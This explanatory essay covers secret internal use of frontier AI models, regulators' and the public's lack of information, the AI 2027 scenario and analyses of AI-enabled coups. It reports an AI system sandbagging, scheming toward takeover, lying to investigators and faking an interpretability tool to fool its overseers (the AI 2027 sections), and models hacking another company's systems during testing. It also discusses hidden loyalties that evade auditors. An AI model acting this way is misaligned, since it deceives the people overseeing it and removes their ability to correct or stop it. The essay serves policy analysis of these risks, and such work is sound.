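# Secret Internal Use of Advanced AI: What Staff, Regulators and the Public Are Not Told

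## What internal deployment is and who is kept from knowing

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, while nobody outside can use it. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do this with nearly every major model. Staff use the new model for programming, research and testing other models for weeks or months before customers get it, and some models are never released. While a model is only used internally, outsiders depend on the company for almost everything they know about it, and often the company tells them nothing.

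The usual definition comes from the safety organisation Apollo Research, whose *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls a deployment internal when a developer makes an AI system available only within its own organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) excludes models still under construction and says deployment starts when the model does useful work.

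There is less agreement on how exclusive the access must be. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several definitions. Meta counts only models available exclusively to its own personnel, while the policy researchers Acharya and Delaney also allow access by a few outside experts whom the company admits. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. Unlike Apollo's definition, theirs covers cases where a company sells a model openly but conceals what the same model does in the company's training work. Apollo's has the advantage of marking the period that matters most for secrecy, when outsiders cannot try the model themselves.

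Internal-only use ends with external release, when the developer makes the model available to customers or the public, or only to selected partners. The release lag is the gap between the best model in use inside a developer and the best one that outsiders can use. It can be measured in time or in capability, and when progress is fast, a short delay can hide a large difference in capability. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for only six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a larger jump in capability than most earlier releases had brought.

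A disclosure trigger is an event that obliges a developer to share information, such as a model's release, an accident, or training that uses more than a set amount of computation. Kwon and Casper find that American and European rules mainly require disclosure when a model is released, an approach lawmakers took from the regulation of ordinary products. Other dangerous industries are regulated differently. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

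Releasing a model also informs people even when no law requires disclosure, because users complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. None of this happens when a model is only used internally. The result is an information asymmetry, in which the developer knows facts that others need to judge or constrain it.

### One model from training to release

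The developer of Heron, an invented model, behaves roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. At first only a restricted group, those the company allows to know about or use the unreleased model, follows the training closely. They save and test intermediate versions, and one looks both useful and worrying. At this point with Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review, its first before widespread staff use of a model, to assure itself that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026.

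The company decides how many of its staff may use Heron. Stix and colleagues describe three arrangements: access for the whole company, for selected teams, or for a few individuals, in the extreme case only the chief executive. Narrow access reduces the risk of careless use, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice what others are doing with the model. This is one reason some writers connect internal deployment with the concentration of power.

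Outside testers are the next to learn about a model, and they can know about it well before the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, which tested it for dangers such as cyberattack, weapons-related knowledge and manipulation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, dated its observations of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to 23 September. It published its summary on 9 November, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text.

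The table shows what each group would normally learn about Heron, and when.

| Stage | Restricted group | Other staff | Regulators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans, compute budget, early scores | Perhaps a code name | Usually nothing, unless a law sets a trigger at some amount of compute | Nothing, or rumour |
| Review before staff use | Test results and worrying behaviour | Little | Usually nothing | Nothing |
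| Staff use | Full results, logs, the projects that rely on the model | With company-wide access, what the model can do in their own work; otherwise little | In some jurisdictions, periodic risk summaries and reports of serious incidents | Nothing, unless the company announces the model or someone leaks it |
| Outside testing | The testers' findings | Whatever the company passes on | Government testers may know the model well; the officials who enforce the law may not | Usually nothing yet |
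| Release | All of the above | The published account and their own experience | Fuller documents, where the law requires them | The system card, and the model itself if the release is general |

What other staff learn is least certain, because companies publish little about their internal access rules. Regulators' knowledge depends a good deal on when companies have to report. California, for example, requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A six-week period of internal use, like Mythos Preview's, can begin and end between two summaries. Kwon and Casper add that officials don't receive the underlying test data they would need to check the company's claims.

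The last row may also never apply, because a duty that begins at release doesn't cover a model that is never released. The company Safe Superintelligence, for example, has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Stix and colleagues infer that the company will very likely keep all its earlier models internal.

### Existence, capability and use

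A company can hide that an internal model exists, how capable it is, or what staff use it for. Kwon and Casper name these as the facts that regulators cannot reliably establish on their own. People often use the word "secret" without distinguishing between the three, although a company may disclose one but not the others.

People who don't know that a model exists can't ask anything else about it. An official may have wide powers to demand test results, for example, but no reason to use them because nobody has told them about the model.

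The public can know that a model exists without knowing all it can do. In the summer of 2025, the public knew that an unreleased OpenAI model had achieved gold-medal performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but outsiders could not test it on anything else. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that its release was still months away. METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) illustrates why knowing about capabilities matters to ordinary people. People who do not know that a program can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene may fall for suspicious pictures that they could otherwise distrust.

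Sometimes, though, a company fails to disclose a capability only because it has not yet discovered it. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers may learn what a model can do, including harmful abilities, only as staff use it in their daily work.

A company can keep its use of a model secret even after releasing the model. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may give it permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Customers get a version that refuses some requests and has no such permissions, so experience with it is a poor guide to the danger of internal use. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to report on use separately from capability. Benchmark scores, and the share of the company's internal computation that goes to internal models, would indicate what the models can do. To judge how they are used, an outsider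 would need to know how long they run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies have so far volunteered much less. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", without saying what it was used for.

### Why developers hold models back

The largest commercial incentive for internal deployment is automating AI research. A model that does the work of an AI researcher helps to build its successor, and Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Income from selling access to the model might be small by comparison, and selling it would give competitors the same tool.

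Competition gives companies a reason for silence as well as for delay, since news of what works inside one company helps the others. In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This argument has some force for technical methods, but much less against telling a regulator who is bound to confidentiality and builds no models. Charnock and colleagues accept that early news of a training run is valuable to competitors, and propose that developers disclose a model's existence to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

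Rivalry can also give a company a public-spirited reason for secrecy. If it announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, other companies might feel compelled to do the same, so silence could slow the race a little. Outsiders cannot check whether a company is silent for this reason or for its own advantage.

A developer may postpone a release until it has more chips, because chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. This shortage is no reason to hide the model. At most it justifies keeping exact allocations private, and Charnock and colleagues think that reporting only high-level figures would protect those well enough.

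Fear of theft, by contrast, does more to justify silence than to justify holding a model back. A thief wants the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and these are on the company's servers whether or not customers can send the model questions. Silence gives some protection, as METR conceded, because a thief may not know there is anything new to steal, but how much is doubtful. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how its researchers design models. Such an intruder may learn of an unannounced model long before the public does.

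Unfinished safety work became a more pressing reason to hold models back in 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cites more than two dozen sources who described a debate inside both companies and among other researchers about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Of all the reasons for holding a model back, this one least justifies secrecy, because outsiders have particular cause to know about a model too dangerous to sell. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but still published a system card of more than 240 pages.

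Another motive for secrecy, unrelated to holding models back, is to avoid scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues observe that a developer who admits to running models with great autonomy and little human oversight may attract scrutiny from the public or regulators. This may well explain some of the silence, but it is hard to see as a justification, because disclosure is meant to allow such scrutiny.

### METR's argument of January 2025

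When METR published its essay, most safety policies at the leading companies centred on tests shortly before public release. METR compared this with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, which make sense because those products mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even before anyone outside the company has access. Thieves may steal its weights, or employees may misuse it for ideological or practical ends. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company's control, and this could happen even during training. All of this can happen before the pre-release tests are run.

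According to the essay, a company that finds a problem with a model can withdraw it if it is public or stop staff from using it if it is internal. But once training has produced the weights, the risk of theft remains even if nobody runs the model. METR also objected that a developer working in secret exposes the public to risks that people do not know about and have not consented to.

METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release, but also to forecast dangerous capabilities and test for them earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest. It asked for better internal security and monitoring, published policies on how developers would handle risks from unreleased models, and stronger whistleblower protection. It did not demand that companies reveal everything immediately, and compared this to the way responsible researchers wait before announcing software flaws.

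In January 2025 this argument rested on how such models might behave, and no incident supported it. Companies accepted parts of it. In a survey response published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI agreed that models at its "Critical" capability level would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them, and said it had no such models. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study.

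Events have since supported the central claim and made the remedy look harder. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that they did so on their own during safety testing. Anthropic did roughly what METR had asked for as a minimum and reviewed Mythos Preview before widespread staff use. But that review could not replace monitoring. The most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out.

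Requiring companies to report earlier also has drawbacks. Companies already rush to finish their safety work before a release, and a compulsory report before staff use could cause the same rush sooner, while the model is still changing. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, nevertheless call for a risk report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use. The alternative is to report at fixed intervals, which puts less pressure on any single launch but means a model can be in use for weeks before anyone outside the company hears of it.

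## The AI 2027 scenario: who knows about each model, and when

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a prediction in the form of a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own models to automate AI research and by late 2027 has systems far more capable than any person. *AI 2027* specifies who knows about each model, sometimes to the exact number of people. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who turned the group's forecasts into a narrative. The web version reports drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

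AI 2027 is meant as a prediction, not advice. When it was published, its writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for such systems to arrive, though their median estimates were later. They consider the chapters up to the end of 2026, which mostly extend existing trends, much better grounded than the rest. OpenBrain's secrecy becomes serious in January 2027, so nearly all of it falls in the more speculative part.

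### Four models

OpenBrain numbers its models. Its competitors start out three to nine months behind. The table gives a season if the story doesn't give a month.

| Model | First internal use | Who learns of it | Public release | What the public believes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | The government, which hears that the model will refuse malicious requests | Early 2026, with a cheaper Agent-1-mini in late 2026 | At first, that AI agents are impressive but unreliable; by late 2026, that AI is "the next big thing" |
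| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 US officials and several Chinese spies | None | Most people underestimate how fast AI is progressing |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | The restricted group; by May the President and advisers have seen an early version; in August close allies get limited access | Only a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, in July 2027 | Until July, the same as for Agent-2; afterwards, that something big is happening, with no agreement on what |
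| Agent-4 | September 2027 | The restricted group | None, but the press reveals its existence in October 2027 | Nothing about Agent-4 until the leak, though AI and OpenBrain are already unpopular |

Agent-1 reaches customers within months. After that OpenBrain keeps its best model for itself, and each month of delay hides more progress as AI speeds up research. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain finds in one month the improvements in training methods that would have taken ten months without AI. The multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, 25 in August and about 50 in September. A three-month delay would hide two and a half years of ordinary research on methods at the June rate, and more than twelve years at the September rate, unless diminishing returns set in first.

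Even after the July release, outsiders know little about what OpenBrain uses internally. The company gives Agent-3-mini to outside evaluators one week before it goes on sale. One of them finds that, after extra training on public biological data, the model gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for designing a bioweapon. By then Agent-3, the stronger model, has been doing OpenBrain's research for four months, and the scenario mentions no independent evaluator testing it.

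### How OpenBrain keeps the secret

In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model. Its real priority is to use Agent-2 for research, and because further training is still improving the model, the company sees no hurry to sell anything. Kokotajlo and colleagues find this ironic. Safety researchers had long worried that people could lose track of what was happening if AI automated AI research inside a company, and OpenBrain uses the same worry to justify telling the public less.

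The restricted group, which AI 2027 calls a silo, has 250 people. Of the 200 from OpenBrain, 140 work on making models more capable, 25 handle security, monitoring and control, 15 assess dangers, 10 work on alignment (the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend), and 10 are executives. If OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees, as one passage suggests, more than nine in ten do not know what Agent-2 can do.

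Of the 50 officials, 15 are from the White House, 10 each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five from the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. All are in the executive branch. OpenBrain keeps that branch informed because nobody else could stop the company, and because officials might find out anyway and resent not having been told. AI 2027 dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided and too poorly informed to intervene.

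In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a companion essay from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo gives a more cynical reason for telling the White House. Even company leaders who wanted power for themselves would have reason to inform a few officials, because doing so can make the secret safer. If an employee reveals the project to a President who knew nothing about it, the President may shut it down. But a President who already knows, and has agreed to help keep the technology from China, will probably see the employee as a traitor.

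America's allies learn much less. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external deployment only, so it tells the British nothing about models it uses only internally. The European Union isn't told either, because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there.

In May, OpenBrain's defence contract begins to require security clearances for everyone who works on its models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their access or their jobs. So do some employees who sympathise with the AI safety movement, because their superiors fear they might blow the whistle. This measure against spies therefore also removes the people most likely to warn the public. By August the White House is also having employees' phones tapped.

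Despite this secrecy, China learns about the models through spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years. In February 2027 they help steal Agent-2's weights. By the time wiretaps expose the last of them in August, China has also learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. For much of 2027, then, the Chinese leadership knows more about OpenBrain's models than the US Congress does. Kokotajlo sees a precedent in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, while Stalin learned about it from spies.

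Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a theft of model weights by China was "quite plausible". The summary of the interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, adds that security experts at major AI companies privately assume Chinese spies have already got in. This claim is second-hand, but if it is right, secrecy is better at keeping information from the public than from China, the companies' most capable rival.

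### The leak

In September, Agent-3, which helps to monitor Agent-4, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when random noise disturbs its internal activity, which suggests that it has been underperforming on purpose. Probes also indicate that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Alignment researchers explain their concerns in an internal memo, and the safety team asks the company's leaders to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

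In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The newspaper reports the warning signs together with test results on bioweapons, persuasion and the automation of office work.

Congress reacts immediately by subpoenaing executives, officials and members of the alignment team. Foreign allies realise that OpenBrain has been showing them obsolete models, and European leaders call for a pause. One American in five now names AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, already uneasy about OpenBrain's power, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. It also considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. The worried researchers present the committee with their case for stopping all internal use of Agent-4.

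The decision stays with a small group, however. Congress can question witnesses but has no seat on the committee, and neither do foreign governments or independent scientists. While the committee deliberates, Agent-4 continues to run much of OpenBrain, including its cybersecurity. Publicity does not make the evidence any more conclusive. The White House tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has now established the oversight it needed.

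### The Oversight Committee in the two endings

The story splits into two endings at the committee's vote. In one, the members vote six to four to keep using Agent-4, and in the other, they vote six to four to slow down, so humanity's survival depends on how two members vote. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears. But the same leak precedes both votes, so it makes caution possible but doesn't guarantee it.

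In the "race" ending, where Agent-4 stays in use, the committee keeps its formal authority but gradually loses actual control. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and the company puts Agent-5 into internal use in November 2027. With access to OpenBrain's emails and chat messages, Agent-5 can predict which evidence would alarm the committee and which would reassure it. For example, it builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts that gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports the model's real thoughts as harmless. OpenBrain once used its information advantage against Congress, and Agent-5 now has a similar advantage over the committee, whose members know about the AI only what it lets them see. The delighted members grant it more autonomy, and by mid-2028 they and other authorities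 accept almost everything it recommends. In 2030 an AI descended from it kills nearly everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee gains real power. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times its previous expertise. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and find that the model has been hiding discoveries it meant to use to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

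OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown, and the remedy concentrates power further. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the most advanced AI projects of five American rivals and have most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders agree in return for a place in the project. The committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Only the full committee can approve changes to the document that sets out the AIs' goals, and its formal orders override those of any individual leader.

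Some of these people fantasise about giving the AIs a hidden loyalty, a concealed disposition to serve one person or group. They are deterred partly because each of them can read the logs of all the others' conversations with the AIs. The new models also reason in plain English, so researchers could probably notice such a loyalty.

The public cannot watch the committee in the same way. During the 2028 election, voters ask who controls the AIs. The Vice President, who is running for President, mentions a group of experts but gives no details. In May 2028 the public receives a smaller version of the latest model, but nobody tells them that it has instructions to improve public sentiment towards AI. The committee keeps the election mostly fair by giving both parties equal access to AI advice, partly out of idealism and partly because one of its members might otherwise blow the whistle.

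In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the committee must eventually either give up its power to democratic institutions or use the AIs to subvert those institutions, and they consider both outcomes plausible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander expects that if alignment succeeds, power will by default go to "a double-digit number of tech oligarchs and US executive branch members". He thinks this group would be too divided for a crushing dictatorship, but still calls its rule a kind of feudalism. Kokotajlo described this ending to Rodriguez as a "terrifying path", even though it is the more hopeful one.

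### Which steps depend on secrecy

Some of the plot would happen even if OpenBrain published everything it knew about its models. China would still want the weights, and the race with DeepCent, which OpenBrain's leaders cite whenever someone proposes to stop, would continue.

Concealing Agent-2 in January 2027 has larger consequences. OpenBrain's American rivals call for regulation in July but fail because the President already supports the company. Had they known in January what Agent-2 could do, they could have started six months earlier, before OpenBrain presented the model to the National Security Council. They might still have failed, since the President listens to technology leaders who oppose drastic action. But Congress could have begun its investigation in the winter, when people still understood the models, instead of in October.

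British testers might not have changed much. They could have examined Agent-3 from March onwards, which would have given a second government its own evidence. But Agent-3 passes OpenBrain's honesty tests on well-defined technical tasks, and Agent-4 recognises when somebody is testing it and behaves well, so an ordinary evaluation before deployment might have reassured everyone.

Secrecy does the most harm in September, when about ten alignment researchers have to work out whether Agent-4 is plotting against the company. In the slowdown ending, AI 2027 guesses at what more people could have achieved. The researchers who join find convincing evidence within weeks, but they can also isolate copies of the model and interrogate them. In the race ending, the whole world has heard about the memo, but outsiders cannot check it, and OpenBrain carries on. To change the result, outsiders would have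 needed access to the model and someone with authority to act on their findings.

Disclosure can help only while people can still understand the system and switch it off, and in the race ending it is too late for that by 2028. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and even suspicious people often feel reassured after long conversations with it.

In the slowdown ending, public ignorance helps keep the committee in power. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that people who understood how much the committee controlled would demand that democratic institutions take over, and that a member who objected to a plot could alert Congress or the press. Congress could do little against a united committee with every AI in government, industry and the armed forces on its side, but it would have a chance if the committee were divided. More openness need not hurt the people in charge. The Vice President's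 poll numbers recover in the summer of 2028, when the administration releases more information and also makes peace with China.

### Whether a company could keep such a secret

In a companion essay, Kokotajlo estimates that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is announced. He expects the leaders of a project that reaches human-level AI to try to lengthen this gap, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up and a forced shutdown. Fewer staff would need to know, because AI would be doing more of the research. He concedes that secrecy would be difficult if training required, for example, continual learning from millions of customers.

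Kokotajlo used to think that openness about such progress would make rivals race harder, but he now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway. This argument is stronger for China, whose spies will probably find out regardless, than for American competitors, who have no comparable spies and could learn a lot from an announcement.

Whether OpenBrain would hold back its best model depends partly on how it makes money. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that OpenBrain is really OpenAI, and that a company like Google would be much more likely to use a vastly improved model internally than to sell it to the public. In another discussion, *What would be a major disagreement, then?*, a participant says that whether OpenBrain would sell its most powerful models is a crux. In the scenario, OpenBrain sells Agent-1 but later holds back its best models to concentrate on research.

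Other critics doubt that one company could get so far ahead. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a forum post about the general idea, expects a lot of competition and thinks a sudden jump in progress is unlikely. But OpenBrain's lead in the scenario is only a few months. In July its American rivals release models close to the one it had in January, and in August DeepCent is two months behind. The lead matters because research has become so fast. Anyone who finds OpenBrain's dominance implausible therefore has to dispute the speed-up more than the secrecy.

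Another problem with the scenario is that it largely ignores freely downloadable models. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention one in early 2026, but it plays no part in what follows. According to *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI*, such models trail the frontier by about a year, so the public would have the frightening capabilities of early 2028 by early 2029. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, predicts that governments will restrict open models once AI masters cyberwarfare, unless developers can guarantee that nobody can train them to hack. The objection is a good one against the scenario's later years, but it is weaker against the account of 2027, because OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to Agent-5 in under a year, before open models could catch up.

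The story also assumes that the officials who know about the models achieve very little. *What would be a major disagreement, then?* discusses a reply, apparently from the scenario's authors, which concedes that the story shows "an incompetent government being puppeted/captured by corporate lobbyists" and promises a new branch in which the government acts competently. If officials were competent, the secrecy of early 2027 might do less harm, because 50 officials know about Agent-2 from the start.

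### A chief executive instead of a committee

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) tells a related story that begins at OpenBrain in July 2027. It assumes that the head of a major AI company is hungry for power and takes the opportunity when it comes. Kastner leaves readers to decide how dubious this assumption is, and calls the story one of a few plausible ones that seem about equally likely. In *AI 2027*, the government partly nationalises AI development in time, so the chief executive is only one member of the committee. The AI Futures Project considers even that much concentration of power undesirable.

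The two stories rely on different secrets. OpenBrain hides what Agent-4 is and what it can do, and one leaked memo is enough to reveal both. Kastner's chief executive benefits from an AI with a hidden loyalty, and people may use such a model every day without discovering whom it serves. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes how a chief executive with the formal right to command the company's AIs could order them to make the next generation secretly obedient, on servers that few or no people were monitoring closely. According to the appendix, this would probably not be illegal. The shared logs in the slowdown ending would protect against it if the chief executive could not use any copy of the model without leaving a record.

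One reader of Kastner's story doubts that subtle manipulation by a loyal AI could make anyone dictator. The reader estimates that it might raise the odds about tenfold at most, and success would still be unlikely because the odds start very low. The reader has little confidence in this estimate, which rests on a guess about how far someone could shift the balance of power by, for example, manipulating social media algorithms.

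## How hidden use could let a few people take control

Alex Kastner's story about a chief executive borrows much of its reasoning from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. It was published in April 2025, the same month as the Apollo Research primer in which Stix and colleagues warned that a company could build up power without anyone outside noticing. Stix and colleagues start with a company's hidden use of AI and trace how it could lead to political power, whereas *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how very advanced AI would change coups, including some routes to power that require no secrecy.

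### Apollo's scenario

Stix and colleagues imagine a company whose best models do its AI research. They assume that most of the improvement from one model to the next comes from software, such as better training methods, and that no rule lets outsiders see it. In this scenario, the resulting models beat top human experts at skills that matter for power, such as political persuasion, military command and hacking.

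Suppose better methods let a company reach the same result each year with a third of the computation it needed the year before, a threefold gain in efficiency. If using AI to do the research raises the yearly gain to ninefold, the company makes two years' normal progress in one, because 9 is 3 × 3. Stix and colleagues call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but it is only a doubling. Research that went three times as fast would bring a 27-fold gain in a year (3 × 3 × 3).

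Outsiders have so far been able to follow AI progress partly by watching companies buy chips and build data centres. Progress in software gives them nothing comparable to watch, so Stix and colleagues think that very rapid improvement inside a company "may not produce any externally visible warning shots". The company would still need a great many chips to run its AI workforce, but it could use the ones it already has, so somebody counting chips would see no change. Outsiders would learn more from how the company divides its chips between customers and its own research, but they don't know this.

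The company now has a workforce that never rests and can be copied at will. Stix and colleagues expect such a company to outcompete human businesses in almost any industry it enters, while regulators work too slowly to respond and unions have few workers left to organise. Secrecy matters mainly before this stage, because it lets the company get this far before anyone has thought about limits. After that, the company can't take over whole industries without its competitors noticing.

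The company may gain political power without anyone intending it, if the government comes to depend on its AI for critical operations and advice. Someone may also seize power deliberately. In an example from Stix and colleagues, one executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. The company has a good reason to keep the group small, because leaks would help its competitors. The group may plan to use the model for its own ends from the start, or drift into it from legitimate work. An executive who misuses an ordinary company needs subordinates to carry out instructions, and they leave documents behind. In this example the model does the work, which could include writing propaganda and finding the psychological weaknesses of people the group wants to influence.

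A small change to a model's standing instructions can make it favour someone. Stix and colleagues mention Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which at one point had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer apparently confirmed this. Outsiders had a chance to discover the instruction because Grok was a public product, but they would have no such chance if an employee told an internal model to put that employee's interests first.

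A group that sets out to take control needs secrecy, at least at first, because the board or the government could otherwise take the model away from it. A group could also gain control without planning to, and that can happen in full view. The argument is weakest at its last step, from having a very capable model to controlling a state. Stix and colleagues list some ways to do this, such as hacking automated weapons or secretly developing new ones, but their list comes from Forethought.

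### Why a coup needs other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though they have been rare in mature democracies. Forethought cites coups that took only 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana in 1981. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson explains how so few can win when the rest of the army should be able to beat them, using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. According to the theory, soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters who capture the radio station and announce that the generals support them can therefore win by convincing soldiers that they will. Even if most soldiers prefer the old government, they don't know that the others do too, and asking is dangerous.

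Such plotters need few active supporters but a lot of passive cooperation, both to take power and to keep it. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because dissatisfaction with it was so widespread. Refusal can also stop a leader much earlier, or at least make an abuse obvious. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

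Forethought's central claim is that AI could do the work of soldiers, civil servants and engineers, so a leader would no longer need their cooperation to take power. Afterwards, the leader could do without even close allies. The army wouldn't have to be fully automated. Davidson told Filan that a plotter might succeed with a tenth of the military's AI systems, provided the rest did nothing during the crisis.

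The claim depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields like weapons design, strategy and hacking, and is cheap enough to run in millions of copies. No such AI existed in April 2025, and Forethought argued only that it was likely enough to prepare for. The argument doesn't require that only one company has the most advanced AI, or that the country is a democracy. It also doesn't require that developers can reliably give an AI the goals they want, because someone plotting to take control might wrongly believe that developers can and go ahead.

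### From internal use to a coup

In one of Forethought's examples, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would make it less productive. The AI is now openly loyal to the company's leaders, and few people are left to object to their orders. A chief executive could then order it to create a hidden loyalty, as in the appendix to *AI 2027*, and each generation of models would pass it on to the next. Eventually the armed forces would deploy systems that these models had designed. Military inspectors might test the systems thoroughly and still find nothing, because the loyalty began inside the company long before the military was involved.

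Giving a model a hidden loyalty would have been very difficult in 2025. Training a model to deceive people took a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed, and the deception was crude enough to discover. If AI automates the research, there may be no colleagues to notice. Forethought leaves open whether a hidden loyalty will always be harder to detect than to create. It is more worried that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or that the company will refuse to show them its training data, perhaps citing national security or trade secrets. Auditors are at a greater disadvantage when the company waits a long time to release its models, since they have to examine a new model with the help of an old one.

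Exclusive access is dangerous even without a hidden loyalty. In 2025 many employees of AI companies could use models with few safeguards. Forethought expects companies to restrict access as models become more dangerous, but thinks a chief executive could demand an exemption and freedom from monitoring, arguing that this would make them more productive. By then, researchers who had needed the models for their work may have lost their jobs. Leaders can also give their own projects more computing power. OpenAI's model o1 scored about 20% on a test of competition mathematics with little computing power and about 80% with much more, so two people using the same model can have very different capabilities.

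Forethought describes several ways to turn these advantages into control of a country, and they depend on secrecy to very different degrees.

| Route to power | What it relies on | Role of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal military AI | Armed forces deploy systems that obey one leader even against the law | Largely irrelevant, since the leader can argue for such systems in public |
| Military AI with a hidden loyalty | The systems serve someone outside the chain of command | Necessary until the coup |
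| Hacking military AI | The plotter has far better hacking skills than the defenders | Necessary for the flaws the plotter has found, helpful for the model that found them |
| Rapid build-up of weapons | AI designs and makes them with no human workers | Necessary if the plotter builds an arsenal from nothing; helpful if the plotter converts factories that everyone knows about |
| Gradual removal of checks on a head of state | Superior political strategy, propaganda, legal advice and surveillance | Helpful |
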